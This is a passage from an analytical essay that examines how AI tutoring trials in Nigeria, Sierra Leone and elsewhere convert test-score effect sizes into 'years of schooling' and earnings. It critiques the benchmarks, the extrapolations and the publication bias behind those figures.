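A student who stays 0.24 SD ahead for the three remaining years of school is still only 0.24 SD ahead at the end. To reach 0.9 LAYS, the lead would have to grow by another 0.24 SD in each of the next two years, without any more sessions. Angrist and colleagues suggest that a lead might grow in this way because students who catch up after falling behind may get more out of every later lesson. The Nigerian trial did not follow students after the programme, so it offers no evidence of such growth. In their main analysis, Angrist and colleagues count effects only for the length of the evaluation, to avoid projecting beyond the data. The figure of 0.3 LAYS is therefore the better supported of the two.

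Angrist and colleagues call the 0.8 SD benchmark artificial and say they preferred a fixed number to a real country's results, which would change over time and might be politically sensitive. They support it with Singh's estimate for Vietnam, with growth of about 1 SD between first and second grade in the United States, and with a calculation from international test scores that gives 0.96 SD a year in the best systems. All three figures are for primary schools. American 15-year-olds gain only about 0.2 SD a year in reading, so 0.8 SD a year is probably far too fast for senior secondary students anywhere, which makes the Nigerian result look smaller than it should.

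The two conversions of the English effect, 1.5 ordinary years and 0.3 high-quality years, use rates for different age groups. The ordinary rate, 0.154 SD a year, was estimated from adults, while the high-quality rate, 0.8 SD a year, is for young children. The second rate is about five times the first, but neither paper found that the best schools teach five times as much in a year as Nigerian ones. When Evans and Yuan used the same method for Finland and the five STEP countries, a year of school added only about twice as much in Finland. At the Finnish rate of 0.3 SD, the Nigerian effect would equal 0.8 years of high-quality schooling.

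Angrist and colleagues report that changing the way they scale test scores hardly affects the ranking of programmes, with correlations above 0.97. They advise readers to look for large, consistent differences and give little weight to small ones. De Simone and colleagues recommend treating such results "as ordinal rather than cardinal", which means using them to rank programmes and not as exact amounts such as "two years of learning".

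### Lifetime earnings

Evans and Yuan proposed a further conversion, from learning into money, so that finance ministers could compare education with other investments. Using the STEP surveys again, they estimated how much more people earn when they read better. De Simone and colleagues applied this to the English effect. There was no estimate for Nigeria, so they used Kenya's, because incomes there are similar. In Kenya, reading scores one SD higher go with wages about 59 percent higher:

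0.238 × 0.588 = 0.14, or a 14 percent rise in wages.

They then multiplied this by Nigeria's income per person and by the share of national income that goes to workers:

0.14 × $6,020 × 0.465 = $392 a year.

Another estimate of the workers' share, 0.748, gives $630 a year. De Simone and colleagues assumed that students would start work at 20 and earn the extra money for 40 years. They discounted these earnings by 3 percent a year, since money in the future is worth less than money today. The total was $7,767 to $12,517 per student, or 161 to 260 times the cost of about $48 per student. The American tutoring programmes they cite for comparison returned 2.4 to 8 times their costs.

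Much of this result depends on using the estimate for Kenya. The estimate for Ghana, the other African country in the survey, was 18 percent per SD and was not statistically significant. Using it would lower the wage gain from 14 percent to 4 percent and the benefits to between 49 and 79 times the costs.

The Kenyan estimate is also hard to interpret as a rise in wages. Evans and Yuan included people who were unemployed or worked without pay, and recorded their earnings as $0.00001 a week because their equation uses the logarithm of wages and zero has no logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from $0.00001 to $50 is about 22 times the distance from $50 to $100. The estimate therefore depends heavily on who had paid work and on the arbitrary value assigned to those who didn't. Using $1 instead could have produced a very different result. This matters most in Kenya, where 17 percent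 of the workforce in the survey had no job, the highest share of the five countries.

Even a better estimate would not show that reading causes the whole difference in earnings. The equation compares people of the same age and sex, but good readers also tend to have more years of schooling, better qualifications and richer parents. If a student's English improves but these other factors stay the same, their earnings may rise by less than the comparison suggests.

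The ratio of benefits to costs also mixes two currencies. The income figure of $6,020 is in international dollars, which adjust for lower prices in Nigeria, while the programme's costs are in ordinary US dollars, converted from naira at the exchange rate. A dollar exchanged for naira buys more in Nigeria than it would in the United States, so the costs are understated relative to the benefits. If a dollar buys three times as much, for example, the benefits are 54 to 87 times the costs instead of 161 to 260.

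All these figures assume that the gain in English lasts throughout a working life. Evans and Yuan call this a strong assumption and say that their earnings figures are illustrations, not predictions, of what a gain could be worth. They also note that if a whole country's students improved, employers might pay a smaller premium for good reading, because more people would read well.

### Years of schooling per $100

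Dividing years of schooling by cost can produce even stranger numbers. Evans and Yuan's most striking example is a programme in Madagascar that told families how much more people with more education earn. It raised test scores by 0.2 SD and cost only $0.40 per student. They calculate that spending $100 in this way would yield 430 additional years of schooling, "if that were possible". (Their table has 370 years. The higher figure seems to come from an arithmetic slip, because 0.2 SD at 6.5 years per SD is 1.3 years per student and not 1.5, as the text has it.)

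The figure of four centuries of schooling per $100 is a total across the roughly 250 students whose families $100 could reach once each. Telling one family the same facts 250 times would not help. The Nigerian figure of 3.2 years per $100 is also a total, covering about two students who each gain 1.5 years by this conversion. It does not show that spending $100 on one student would produce 3.2 years of learning.

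## Whether a gain over weeks can be counted in years

"Nearly two years of typical learning in just six weeks" combines an amount of learning with a length of time. A reader could take it to describe the size of a difference in test scores, what the students now know, or how fast they were learning. The Nigerian trial can support only a claim about the difference in scores.

### Three readings of "two years in six weeks"

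The narrowest reading is that treated students outscored control students by as much as a typical student's score rises in two years. The formula calculates only this comparison. If the other premises hold, the trial's data support this reading, at least for the day of the test.

The students were in the first of three years of senior secondary school, and the English sessions and questions covered only a few weeks of that year's curriculum. The results therefore don't support reading the phrase to mean that the students learned everything schools teach in two years, which would have made them nearly ready to leave.

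Third, the phrase might describe a speed. De Simone and colleagues count 36 weeks in a school year, so two years of learning in six weeks would be twelve times the usual pace. A school that understood the result this way would expect another two years of progress from the next six weeks. The trial stopped after six weeks, so it could not test this, but the paper estimates what a full year would achieve.

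### A full school year at the same rate

De Simone and colleagues first estimate the effect of attending one more session. It is 0.033 SD on the whole test, which they lower to 0.031 by assuming that the 3.5 percent of students who never came would not have benefited. Two sessions a week for 36 weeks makes 72 sessions:

72 × 0.031 = 2.23 SD.

For a student with the trial's average attendance of 72 percent, they project a gain of 1.55 SD, and for one who attends half the sessions, 1.2 SD. (The paper describes the 1.55 SD as the result of 21 weeks' attendance, but at this rate it would take 50 sessions, or 25 weeks.)

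The paper does not convert these projections into years of schooling. At its own rate of about 6.5 years per SD, they come to

2.23 × 6.5 = 14.5 years and

1.55 × 6.5 = 10.1 years.

With full attendance, one year of after-school sessions would be worth more than all twelve years of primary and secondary school. The larger projection exceeds both Bloom's two sigma and the range of the data behind the benchmark. In Evans and Yuan's survey, adults with 12 years of schooling scored 1.75 SD higher in reading than adults with none. It is much more plausible that the effect would stop growing at this rate than that two sessions a week would do more for a 15-year-old than an entire school career.

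The projection assumes a linear effect, so the 72nd session adds as much as the average session in the trial. De Simone and colleagues consider this reasonable because the relationship between attendance and scores looks straight when plotted, and because they expect a chatbot to remain useful as it adapts to the student. They also added the square of attendance to their equation, which allows the line to bend, but this term was not statistically significant.

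But a result that is not significant can simply mean that the data are too imprecise to show a bend. With the squared term, the equation is roughly

gain = 0.013 × sessions + 0.002 × sessions².

The standard error of the squared term is 0.003, so its true value could plausibly lie between about −0.004 and 0.008. The linear term is not significant either. Taken literally, the equation predicts a gain of about 11 SD after 72 sessions, or more than 70 years of schooling. If the squared term were −0.002, which is well within the margin of error, and the linear term were 0.057, the gain after 12 sessions would still be about 0.4 SD, but the curve would stop rising at about the 14th session, one week after the trial ended. The data fit both curves because no student attended more than 12 sessions.

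Even within those 12 sessions, the shape of the curve depends on comparing students who chose how many to attend. Students with better exam results and students from better-off families attended slightly more. The equation adjusts for an earlier exam, but students who attended more may also have been more motivated and may have studied more at home.

De Simone and colleagues also report that the first few days seemed to have little or no effect, while students got used to the technology. They conclude that their estimate of the gain per session may be too low. The slow start also means that the relationship between sessions attended and learning gains was not a straight line during the six weeks they observed.

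Effects measured in SDs need not add up over time, even if every session works equally well. Suppose each session raises students' scores on questions about its topic by 10 percentage points. A test on six weeks of topics would then show a gain of 10 points, and so would a test on 36 weeks of topics. If the two tests have the same SD, the effect size is the same, even though the students have learned six times as much extra material after 36 weeks. For the effect size to grow, the sessions have to build skills that help with every topic, such as a larger vocabulary. English practice probably does some of this, so a longer programme might well have a larger effect, but there is no reason to expect one six times as large.

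Comparison with an earlier programme in India suggests that effects do not grow in proportion to time. De Simone and colleagues took their projection method from a study of this programme, which offered after-school lessons with adaptive software. It raised scores by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi over four and a half months. These effects are similar to those in Nigeria, although the Indian programme lasted about three times as long.

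### Why short trials can find large effects

Most studies of AI tutoring are short. Chung and colleagues examined the 44 studies of learning performance in a review of ChatGPT research and found that 31 lasted eight weeks or less.

Short trials often test students as soon as the teaching ends. In Nigeria, the last sessions took place on 11 July 2024, and students sat the final test on 11 and 12 July. The schools held their own English exam on 12 July, so neither result shows whether the gain lasted. The benchmark comes mostly from adults who had left school, often many years earlier. The conversion therefore divides what students knew within a day of the last session by the reading ability that adults still had years later.

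Students also had little time to forget the material on the tests. The English questions in Nigeria and half of the questions in Sierra Leone covered what classes had studied during the trial.

Novelty may help too, since students often work harder with a new tool and then lose interest. The records from Sierra Leone are ambiguous. According to Google, conversations with Gemini fell from 1,186 in the second week to 679 in the last full week, but messages rose from 11,834 to 15,270, so students were having fewer but longer conversations. Eight weeks may also be too short for the novelty to wear off. In Nigeria, many students had trouble creating accounts, which may have dampened any early enthusiasm.

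A short programme can add hours that would be hard to sustain. The Nigerian programme offered 18 hours of English on top of normal lessons, and a student with average attendance received about 13. Over a full year, the same timetable would add 108 hours. In Sierra Leone, Gemini replaced half of the ordinary mathematics lessons, so total mathematics hours stayed the same.

Despite this difference, the effects per hour were similar. Each 90-minute session in Nigeria added 0.025 SD in English, or about 0.017 SD an hour, while each hour with Gemini in Sierra Leone added 0.016 SD in mathematics. The Sierra Leone result seems more impressive because students gave up an hour of ordinary teaching for each hour with Gemini, though how much they lost depends on what they had been learning in those lessons.

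### What ordinary classes learned in the same weeks

The control classes in Sierra Leone gained only 0.007 SD during the trial. If this figure is accurate, students lost very little when Gemini replaced half their lessons, and the hours with Gemini were close to extra hours of teaching. But the figure has a standard error of 0.091 SD, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.19 SD.

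The trial's nine weeks are about a quarter of a 36-week school year. At the adult-literacy benchmark of 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year, the control classes should have gained about 0.04 to 0.05 SD, which is well within the range. Singh's faster rates for children in Ethiopia and India imply a gain of 0.09 to 0.10 SD, which is also well within it. The control classes therefore can't show which benchmark is right for Sierra Leone.

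The conversion is very uncertain. At the measured rate of growth, the effect of Gemini would equal many years of local schooling. But four times the upper limit is 0.74 SD a year, and at that rate the same effect would equal about four months. Testing control classes at the start and end of a full school year, in many more schools, would narrow this range and give a benchmark for the right subject, age group and country.

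Comparing growth over the same weeks requires no assumptions about the rest of the year. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026), for example, reports that students with both a human tutor and an AI tutor made about twice the progress expected for that period, based on American norms for the same test. This comparison has a different weakness, because the norms come from students across the country rather than a randomly chosen control group.

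### How much of a gain lasts

Fade-out is the shrinking of a programme's effect after it ends. Treated students may forget what they learned, or control students may catch up. Control students in Nigeria could plausibly catch up, since the sessions covered topics they were also studying in class and could revise later.

Most of a gain can fade within a year, even after a long programme. *Remedying Education* (Banerjee, Cole and colleagues, 2007) tested two programmes in Indian city schools. Remedial teaching raised scores by 0.28 SD and computer-assisted mathematics by 0.47 SD. A year after the programmes ended, the gains among the children they targeted had shrunk to about 0.10 SD. At 6.5 years per SD, the mathematics gain converts to about three years of schooling at the end of the programme and about eight months a year later.

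The evidence on fade-out for AI tools covers much shorter periods. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). On another test a week later, they scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 SD).

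The lead shrank by nearly half in percentage points but by only a quarter in SDs, because scores on the later test were less spread out (the SD was about 19 points, compared with 26). With so few students, both estimates have wide margins of error. The gain lasted better among students who had used AI to explain the material than among those who had it write for them, although students chose how to use it. Even the later effect, which came from about half an hour of study, would convert to 1.4 years of schooling at the Nigerian paper's rate.

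A larger experiment shows that success during practice can be a poor guide to what students remember. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee, who spent one class period on NUMI, a mathematics practice platform. Half of the students had an AI tutor, and the rest saw worked solutions after their mistakes. Separately, the researchers randomly chose half of the students to follow a "mastery" rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on. About a week later, the students took a test with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on another.

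Among students without the AI tutor, the mastery rule raised the share who got three answers right in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. A week later, the rule had no detectable effect on their scores. A test at the end of the class might have made it look very effective.

The AI tutor had a modest effect. Among students under the mastery rule, those with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake, but they took nearly three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. On the later test, 40.2 percent of students with the tutor correctly answered the question matching the first exercise, compared with 37.0 percent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). The two groups did almost equally well on the matching question from the topic they had not practised, which suggests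 that any benefit was limited to the topic they had practised. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe the results as "not transformational".

### AI tutors over a full school year

The Khanmigo trial in Tennessee is the best available test of whether gains build up over a longer period. Philip Oreopoulos, who also worked on the NUMI experiment, and Nina Low report it in *One Click Away*. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khanmigo alongside Khan Academy's practice exercises. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software.

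| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average hours of practice per treated student | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| Effect of assignment to the programme (SD) | 0.020 | 0.084 |
| Estimated effect of taking part all year (SD) | 0.024 | 0.142 |

Only the second year's effect was statistically significant, although the trial was too small to show that the two years really differed.

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers the higher estimate, 0.14 SD, which he calls "the number I want to anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is the effect on all assigned students divided by the share of the year they spent in remedial sessions. This calculation assumes that students got no further benefit once they had improved enough to leave the sessions. If they kept some benefit, 0.14 SD is too high.

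The trial also offers some direct evidence that gains do not accumulate steadily. In the second year, students who were new to the programme gained 0.219 SD, while those assigned to it for a second year gained 0.093 SD. If each year added the same amount, the two groups should have gained about equally. Oreopoulos and Low treat this result as exploratory because it comes from a small and selective group of students who stayed in the study for both years. Those still eligible for remedial lessons in the second year may have been those the programme had helped least.

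The trial provides little evidence about fade-out, because students who had been in the programme in the first year had only a tiny lead before the summer holiday. After it, they scored only 0.005 SD higher than the others.

The trial is also a weak test of what an AI tutor can do, because students rarely used Khanmigo. Almost all of them tried it, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a maths question or a step of reasoning. The programme added about 0.007 SD per hour of practice, within the range of 0.005 to 0.009 SD that other research found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The gains may therefore have come mainly from the practice exercises.

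Low use was an even greater problem in a study of an AI literacy tutor in American elementary schools. According to LA School Report, children were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Carly Robinson, as saying that the children never used the tutor nearly enough to show whether it worked.

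These results don't rule out large gains from a year of regular, supervised use. In Sierra Leone, where teachers built Gemini into their lessons, classes used it for more hours than Google had requested. But the Nigerian projection of 1.55 SD assumes that students would attend sessions as often over 36 weeks as they did over six.

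## Chance, selection and publication bias

Even with a perfect benchmark, the converted figure will be wrong if chance made the trial's estimate too high or too low. Readers are also more likely to hear about high estimates, because researchers, journals and companies have more reason to publicize a success than a failure.

### Confidence intervals in years

The published conversion for Sierra Leone leaves out most of the uncertainty in the trial. Dividing the lower end of Google's confidence interval by the faster benchmark and the upper end by the slower one gives

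0.027 ÷ 0.21 = 0.1 years and

0.488 ÷ 0.15 = 3.3 years.

The result is compatible with anything from about six weeks of extra schooling to more than three years. The trial therefore did not rule out a gain of less than a year, and Google's range of 1.2 to 1.7 years is not a margin of error. The trial is fairly good evidence that the effect was above zero but poor evidence of its size.

The range of 0.1 to 3.3 years is slightly too wide, because the trial and the benchmark are unlikely to be wrong in the worst direction at once. To combine two independent errors in a division, statisticians express each as a share of its own estimate, square the shares, add them and take the square root. The standard error of the effect was 0.115 SD, or 45 percent of the estimate of 0.258 SD. Suppose the benchmark is 0.18 SD a year with a standard error of 0.03, or 17 percent. The combined error is

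√(0.45² + 0.17²) = 0.48, or 48 percent.

The trial's effect converts to 1.4 years of schooling, with an interval of 0.1 to 2.8 years. Leaving out the benchmark's error would narrow the interval only slightly, to 0.2 to 2.7 years.

The benchmark's error would matter much more in a larger trial. With about fifteen times as many classrooms, the standard error of the effect might fall to 0.03 SD. The interval would then be 1.1 to 1.8 years without the benchmark's error and 0.9 to 2.0 years with it. Enrolling more students reduces the effect's standard error but not the benchmark's. A standard error of 0.03 SD for the benchmark also understates its uncertainty, since the growth rates Singh measured for children in Ethiopia and India were about twice the benchmark of 0.18 SD.

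### The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect

The trial's public registry entry, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025), gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.257 SD, calculated before the lessons began. This is the smallest true effect that the trial would have an 80 percent chance of finding statistically significant.

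They assumed 48 classrooms of 30 students each. They also assumed that 7 percent of the variation in scores would be between classrooms, after adjusting for students' characteristics, and the other 93 percent between students in the same classroom. The expected standard error was therefore

√(4 × (0.07 + 0.93 ÷ 30) ÷ 48) = 0.092 SD.

An estimate has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. For an 80 percent chance of reaching that point, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. With a standard error of 0.092, that is an effect of about 0.257.

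The estimate of 0.258 SD is almost identical to the minimum detectable effect of 0.257 SD, but only by coincidence. The threshold for significance is lower than the minimum detectable effect. The match also makes the trial look more precise than it was. The actual standard error was 0.115 SD instead of 0.092 SD, so the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.32 SD or more. If the true effect was 0.257 SD, the chance of a significant result was about 60 percent.

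### How significance selects large estimates

With a standard error of 0.115 SD, a positive estimate is significant only if it exceeds about 0.23 SD. If the true effect of Gemini were 0.10 SD, any significant positive estimate would therefore be more than twice the true effect. Most repetitions of the trial would find no significant effect, and the few that found a significant benefit would be those in which chance had favoured the treated classes.

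The table extends this example to other true effects, assuming the same standard error and a bell-shaped spread of estimates.

| True effect (SD) | Chance of a significant positive result | Average significant estimate (SD) | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% | 0.28 | 5.6 times |
| 0.10 | 13% | 0.29 | 2.9 times |
| 0.20 | 40% | 0.31 | 1.6 times |
| 0.30 | 73% | 0.35 | 1.2 times |
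| 0.40 | 93% | 0.42 | 1.04 times |

The average statistically significant estimate barely changes as the true effect rises from 0.05 to 0.20 SD. Readers who see only significant results from trials of this size will therefore find reported effects of around 0.3 SD, or 1.4 to 2 years of schooling, whether the true effect is three months or more than a year.

This exaggeration is common in education research. Sims, Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying "Promising Trials Bias" in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education*, examined 22 trials that the Education Endowment Foundation, a publicly funded body in England, had considered promising. They assumed a plausible true effect for each trial from outside evidence, such as the median effect of other programmes for the same subject and age. They then simulated each trial many times and selected the estimates that would have counted as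 promising. On average, these overstated the assumed effect by 52 percent or more, though they rarely had the wrong sign. If the Sierra Leonean estimate were too high by the same proportion, the true effect would be 0.17 SD, or 0.8 to 1.1 years of schooling.

Random assignment does not prevent this because, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out, a randomized trial gives an unbiased estimate only if all results are reported. In *A chain as strong as its strongest link?* (2023), he describes a feedback loop in which inflated results lead researchers to expect large effects and plan trials too small to detect realistic ones. The significant results of those trials are then inflated too. The Sierra Leonean trial was large for an AI tutoring trial, but its planned minimum detectable effect was still higher than three-quarters of the effects that Evans and Yuan collected from randomized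 trials in low- and middle-income countries.

### What this implies for the Sierra Leonean result

None of this shows that the true effect of Gemini is small. Before trials are selected by their results, an estimate from a well-run trial is as likely to be too low as too high. The estimate of 0.258 SD is consistent with a true effect of that size, and the interval extends equally far above and below it. The exaggeration arises only if people would not have heard of the trial, or would have given it less attention, if it had shown no effect.

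Registration makes an unfavourable result harder to hide. Google's researchers registered the trial on 18 September 2025, before lessons started on 6 October, and named mathematics scores as the main outcome. If they had later presented a different outcome as the main one, readers could have noticed. Google also plans to release reports during its series of trials. If it publishes every result, readers can average them all, and selection by significance will not bias the average.

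The registry gives weaker assurance about the statistical analysis. Google reports that it preregistered its analysis plan, but the registry shows that it uploaded the plan on 27 January 2026, more than seven weeks after the lessons ended. The researchers may have written the plan earlier, and the entry doesn't show whether they had seen the scores before uploading it. The timing matters because the effect was statistically significant only after adjusting for students' first scores. This adjustment is standard practice, however, and Google also published the unadjusted estimate. It disclosed that it had dropped a planned analysis of five areas of mathematics because the test had too few questions on each.

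### How researchers estimate publication bias

Publication bias works the same way across a body of research. If ten teams test similar tutors and only the three with significant results publish, the average of the published effects will be too high even if every team worked honestly. A meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, will reproduce the error and make the inflated average look more certain.

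Researchers can't count unpublished studies directly, so they look for signs of them in the published ones. One method is to compare the studies' precision with their results. Small studies need large effects to reach significance, so if the non-significant ones are missing, the small studies that remain will have larger effects than the big ones. Suppose studies with a standard error of 0.30 SD have an average effect of 0.60 SD, and those with a standard error of 0.10 SD have an average effect of 0.30 SD. A straight line through these two points reaches 0.15 SD at a standard error of zero, which is the estimated effect for an infinitely large study.

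Another approach, called a selection model, is based on statistical significance. If many results fall just above the threshold for significance and hardly any fall just below it, the model treats the gap as a sign that some results below the threshold are missing, and gives more weight to the ones that were published.

Both approaches can be wrong. Small studies may have effects that really are larger, for example because researchers can supervise a few classrooms closely, and the straight-line method would treat that difference as bias. Some researchers therefore fit many models, including ones with no bias and ones with no effect, and average the results, giving more weight to the models that fit the data better.

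### Bias in research on AI and learning

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, the largest analysis of this kind, František Bartoš and colleagues gathered 1,840 effect sizes from the studies in 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. After adjusting for it and averaging across statistical models, they estimated a mean effect of 0.196 SD, with an interval of 0.000 to 0.323. This was about a third of the unadjusted average, which must have been around 0.6 SD. Studies published before and after 2023 gave similar results.

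Using Evans and Yuan's benchmarks, the correction reduces the average effect from about three or four years of schooling to about one, with an interval from zero to 2.2 years.

A typical AI tool's effect may be far from the average of 0.196 SD. Bartoš and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in another study would probably fall, of −1.5 to 1.9 SD. At 0.15 SD a year, that range runs from ten years of schooling lost to nearly thirteen gained. The studies differ so much in their tools, students, tests and quality that their average does little to predict what a particular tutor will do. Bartoš and colleagues could not find a type of study in which the benefits were consistent.

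This pattern doesn't appear in every subject. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, found no sign of publication bias in its studies of learning, but their average effect was small, staying between 0.06 and 0.21 SD when the researchers left out one study at a time. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics that is updated as new studies appear, found weak evidence against publication bias, with an estimated 27 percent probability of bias. Its adjusted effect was 0.50 SD, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.72. At Evans and Yuan's benchmarks, the average effect in mathematics would equal 2.4 to 3.3 years of schooling, while the effect in programming might equal only a few months.

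### Two influential ChatGPT meta-analyses

Two meta-analyses published in 2025 did much to create the impression that ChatGPT has very large effects. Deng and colleagues combined 62 studies and found an average effect of 0.70 SD on academic performance. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan combined 51 studies and found an effect of 0.87 SD on learning performance. The method used for the Nigerian and Sierra Leonean trials would convert the first effect to between 3.3 and 4.7 years of schooling, and the second to between 4.1 and 5.8 years.

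*Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalysed Wang and Fan's data and found much smaller effects and no evidence of a benefit after adjustment. The remaining data were too weak to show either that ChatGPT helps or that it does not.

Lawson, Martella and colleagues also report in *Color Me Confounded* (2026) that the 51 articles in Wang and Fan's meta-analysis included a duplicate, a retracted article and another meta-analysis. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's meta-analysis on 22 April 2026 because discrepancies had reduced the editor's confidence in its analysis and conclusions. By then, other researchers had cited it hundreds of times, as the education researcher Ben Williamson notes in *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*.

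Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) also criticize Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis in *ChatGPT in education*. They argue that an effect means little unless the study describes what students did with ChatGPT, describes what the control group did, and uses a valid test of learning. They checked some of the studies in the meta-analysis, and only a small minority met all three conditions. They conclude that the average effect could be too high or too low.

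Lawson and colleagues later checked all 62 studies, which contained 63 comparisons between students with and without ChatGPT. Both groups clearly had similar teaching methods, equal practice for the test and equal time in only six comparisons. In 20, the groups clearly differed in at least one of these ways, usually to the advantage of the ChatGPT group. The other 37 did not report enough to tell. ChatGPT users did significantly better on a direct test of learning in 27 comparisons, only one of which was among the six that were clearly fair.

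In seven comparisons, students could use ChatGPT during the final test. In one, they used it to translate a text while the control group translated without any tools. These results measure how well students perform with ChatGPT's help, and can't be converted into years of schooling, because schooling is supposed to leave students able to do the work themselves.

Adjusting for publication bias can't correct these faults, because the methods estimate which results are missing and assume the published ones are accurate. The trials in Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Ghana and Taipei are better evidence than most of the studies in these meta-analyses, since all four randomly assigned students and tested them without the chatbot. The low quality of much ChatGPT research is therefore a reason to distrust the large averages, but not to dismiss those trials. The studies Deng and colleagues combined were published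 by August 2024, so they tested much weaker models than students can use now.

### Smaller effects in larger studies

Larger studies also tend to report smaller effects in education research unrelated to AI. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, collected 1,942 effect sizes from 747 randomized trials that used standardized tests. The median effect was 0.10 SD overall, 0.24 SD in trials with 100 students or fewer, and 0.03 SD in trials with more than 2,000. Kraft suggests treating any effect of 0.20 SD or more as large.

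Evans and Yuan found the same overall median effect, 0.10 SD, in low- and middle-income countries, and a similar decline in effects as study size increased. The table converts their medians into years of schooling, using the benchmarks that Google used.

| Students in the trial | Median effect (SD) | Years at 0.15–0.21 SD a year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 732 | 0.23 | 1.1–1.5 |
| 733 to 2,048 | 0.14 | 0.7–0.9 |
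| 2,049 to 4,974 | 0.09 | 0.4–0.6 |
| More than 4,974 | 0.06 | 0.3–0.4 |

By these standards, the AI trials' results were good but not extraordinary. The Sierra Leonean effect of 0.26 SD is nearly twice the median for trials of its size, but about a third of the effects in that group were at least as large. The Ghanaian effect of 0.36 SD is near the top quarter for small trials. The Nigerian effect on English of 0.24 SD is about average for a small trial if only the 654 students in the main analysis are counted, and well above average for a medium-sized trial if all 1,328 in the lottery are. Converting the effects to years hides this, because even a very ordinary effect from a small trial converts to more than a year of schooling.

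Publication bias probably explains part of the decline. Evans and Yuan tested for this bias by comparing randomized trials in journals with those in working papers and reports. The median effect was 0.09 SD in journals and 0.11 SD in the others, so journals do not seem to have favoured large effects. But their comparison leaves out trials that researchers never wrote up.

Programmes also become harder to run well as they grow. In Sierra Leone, a monitor stayed at each of the 12 schools throughout the trial to charge devices and solve technical problems. A national programme might not be able to afford that. Kraft reports that the US Department of Education chose 67 programmes for funding because of their earlier success, but only 12 had significant positive effects at a larger scale.

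Trials whose funders commit to publishing the results avoid most publication bias, and they usually find small effects. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) examined 141 trials commissioned by the Education Endowment Foundation and its American counterpart, involving more than 1.2 million students. The average effect was 0.06 SD, and the average confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide. At 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year, the rate Chung and colleagues chose for high-performing systems, the average effect equals two to four months of schooling, but the average interval is 12 to 18 months wide. Even large and expensive trials are therefore often too imprecise for a conversion into months to mean much.

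### Corrected effects in years

Evidence from earlier trials can help to correct a new estimate. The usual method takes a weighted average of the new result and what one would have expected beforehand, and gives the new result more weight if it is precise. Suppose one expected an effect of 0.10 SD in Sierra Leone, the median that Evans and Yuan found, and believed that the true effects of different programmes have an SD of 0.15 around that figure. The trial's weight would be

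0.15² ÷ (0.15² + 0.115²) = 0.63,

and the corrected effect would be

0.10 + 0.63 × (0.258 − 0.10) = 0.20 SD.

The corrected effect equals 11 to 16 months of schooling by Google's benchmarks, compared with the published 1.2 to 1.7 years. Its interval is still wide, at 0.02 to 0.38 SD, or 0.1 to 2.5 years.

The answer depends on the starting assumptions. It is 0.17 SD if programmes are assumed to differ less, with an SD of 0.10, and 0.23 SD if they are assumed to differ much more, with an SD of 0.25. It would also be reasonable to expect more from an AI tutor than from the median programme, since many programmes in Evans and Yuan's collection, such as deworming and cash transfers, do not teach anything.

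A ministry deciding whether to buy a tutor for a whole country also needs to adjust for scale. In Evans and Yuan's data, the median effect in the largest trials is a little over 40 percent of the median in trials the size of the Sierra Leonean one. If Gemini's effect shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 0.258 to 0.11 SD, or about six to nine months of schooling. This reduction already corrects for some of the exaggeration in smaller trials, so applying it to the corrected figure of 0.20 SD would correct for part of that exaggeration twice.

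## How the claims spread and what they lead people to expect

Most people who hear about an AI tutoring trial see a figure in years of schooling in a blog post, a headline or a government announcement, and never see the effect size or benchmark behind it. The Nigerian and Sierra Leonean figures are recent enough to trace from one version to the next.

### Two years in Nigeria

The best-known version of the Nigerian claim, "nearly two years of typical learning in just six weeks", comes from a World Bank blog post by De Simone and colleagues in January 2025. The paper came out in May, so for about four months nobody outside the team could check the calculation. The post gave an effect of about 0.3 SD but didn't name the benchmark or explain that the effect was on the whole test, including the questions about AI and digital skills.

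News sites picked up the blog post. The Decoder's headline, *AI tutoring helps Nigerian students gain two years of learning*, left out "nearly" and "typical". The article kept "nearly" but wrongly reported better results "in other subjects during final exams months after the program ended" and described this as a lasting impact. The exam the researchers analysed was in English, and students sat it the day after the last session. The blog post had mentioned only "end-of-year curricular exams" that covered more than the programme did.

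The team was more careful after the paper came out. In the World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, they put the gain at roughly "1.5 to 2 years of typical learning progress in similar settings" and reported both the English effect and the overall effect. They also wrote that they could not isolate the chatbot's effect and did not know whether the gains would last.

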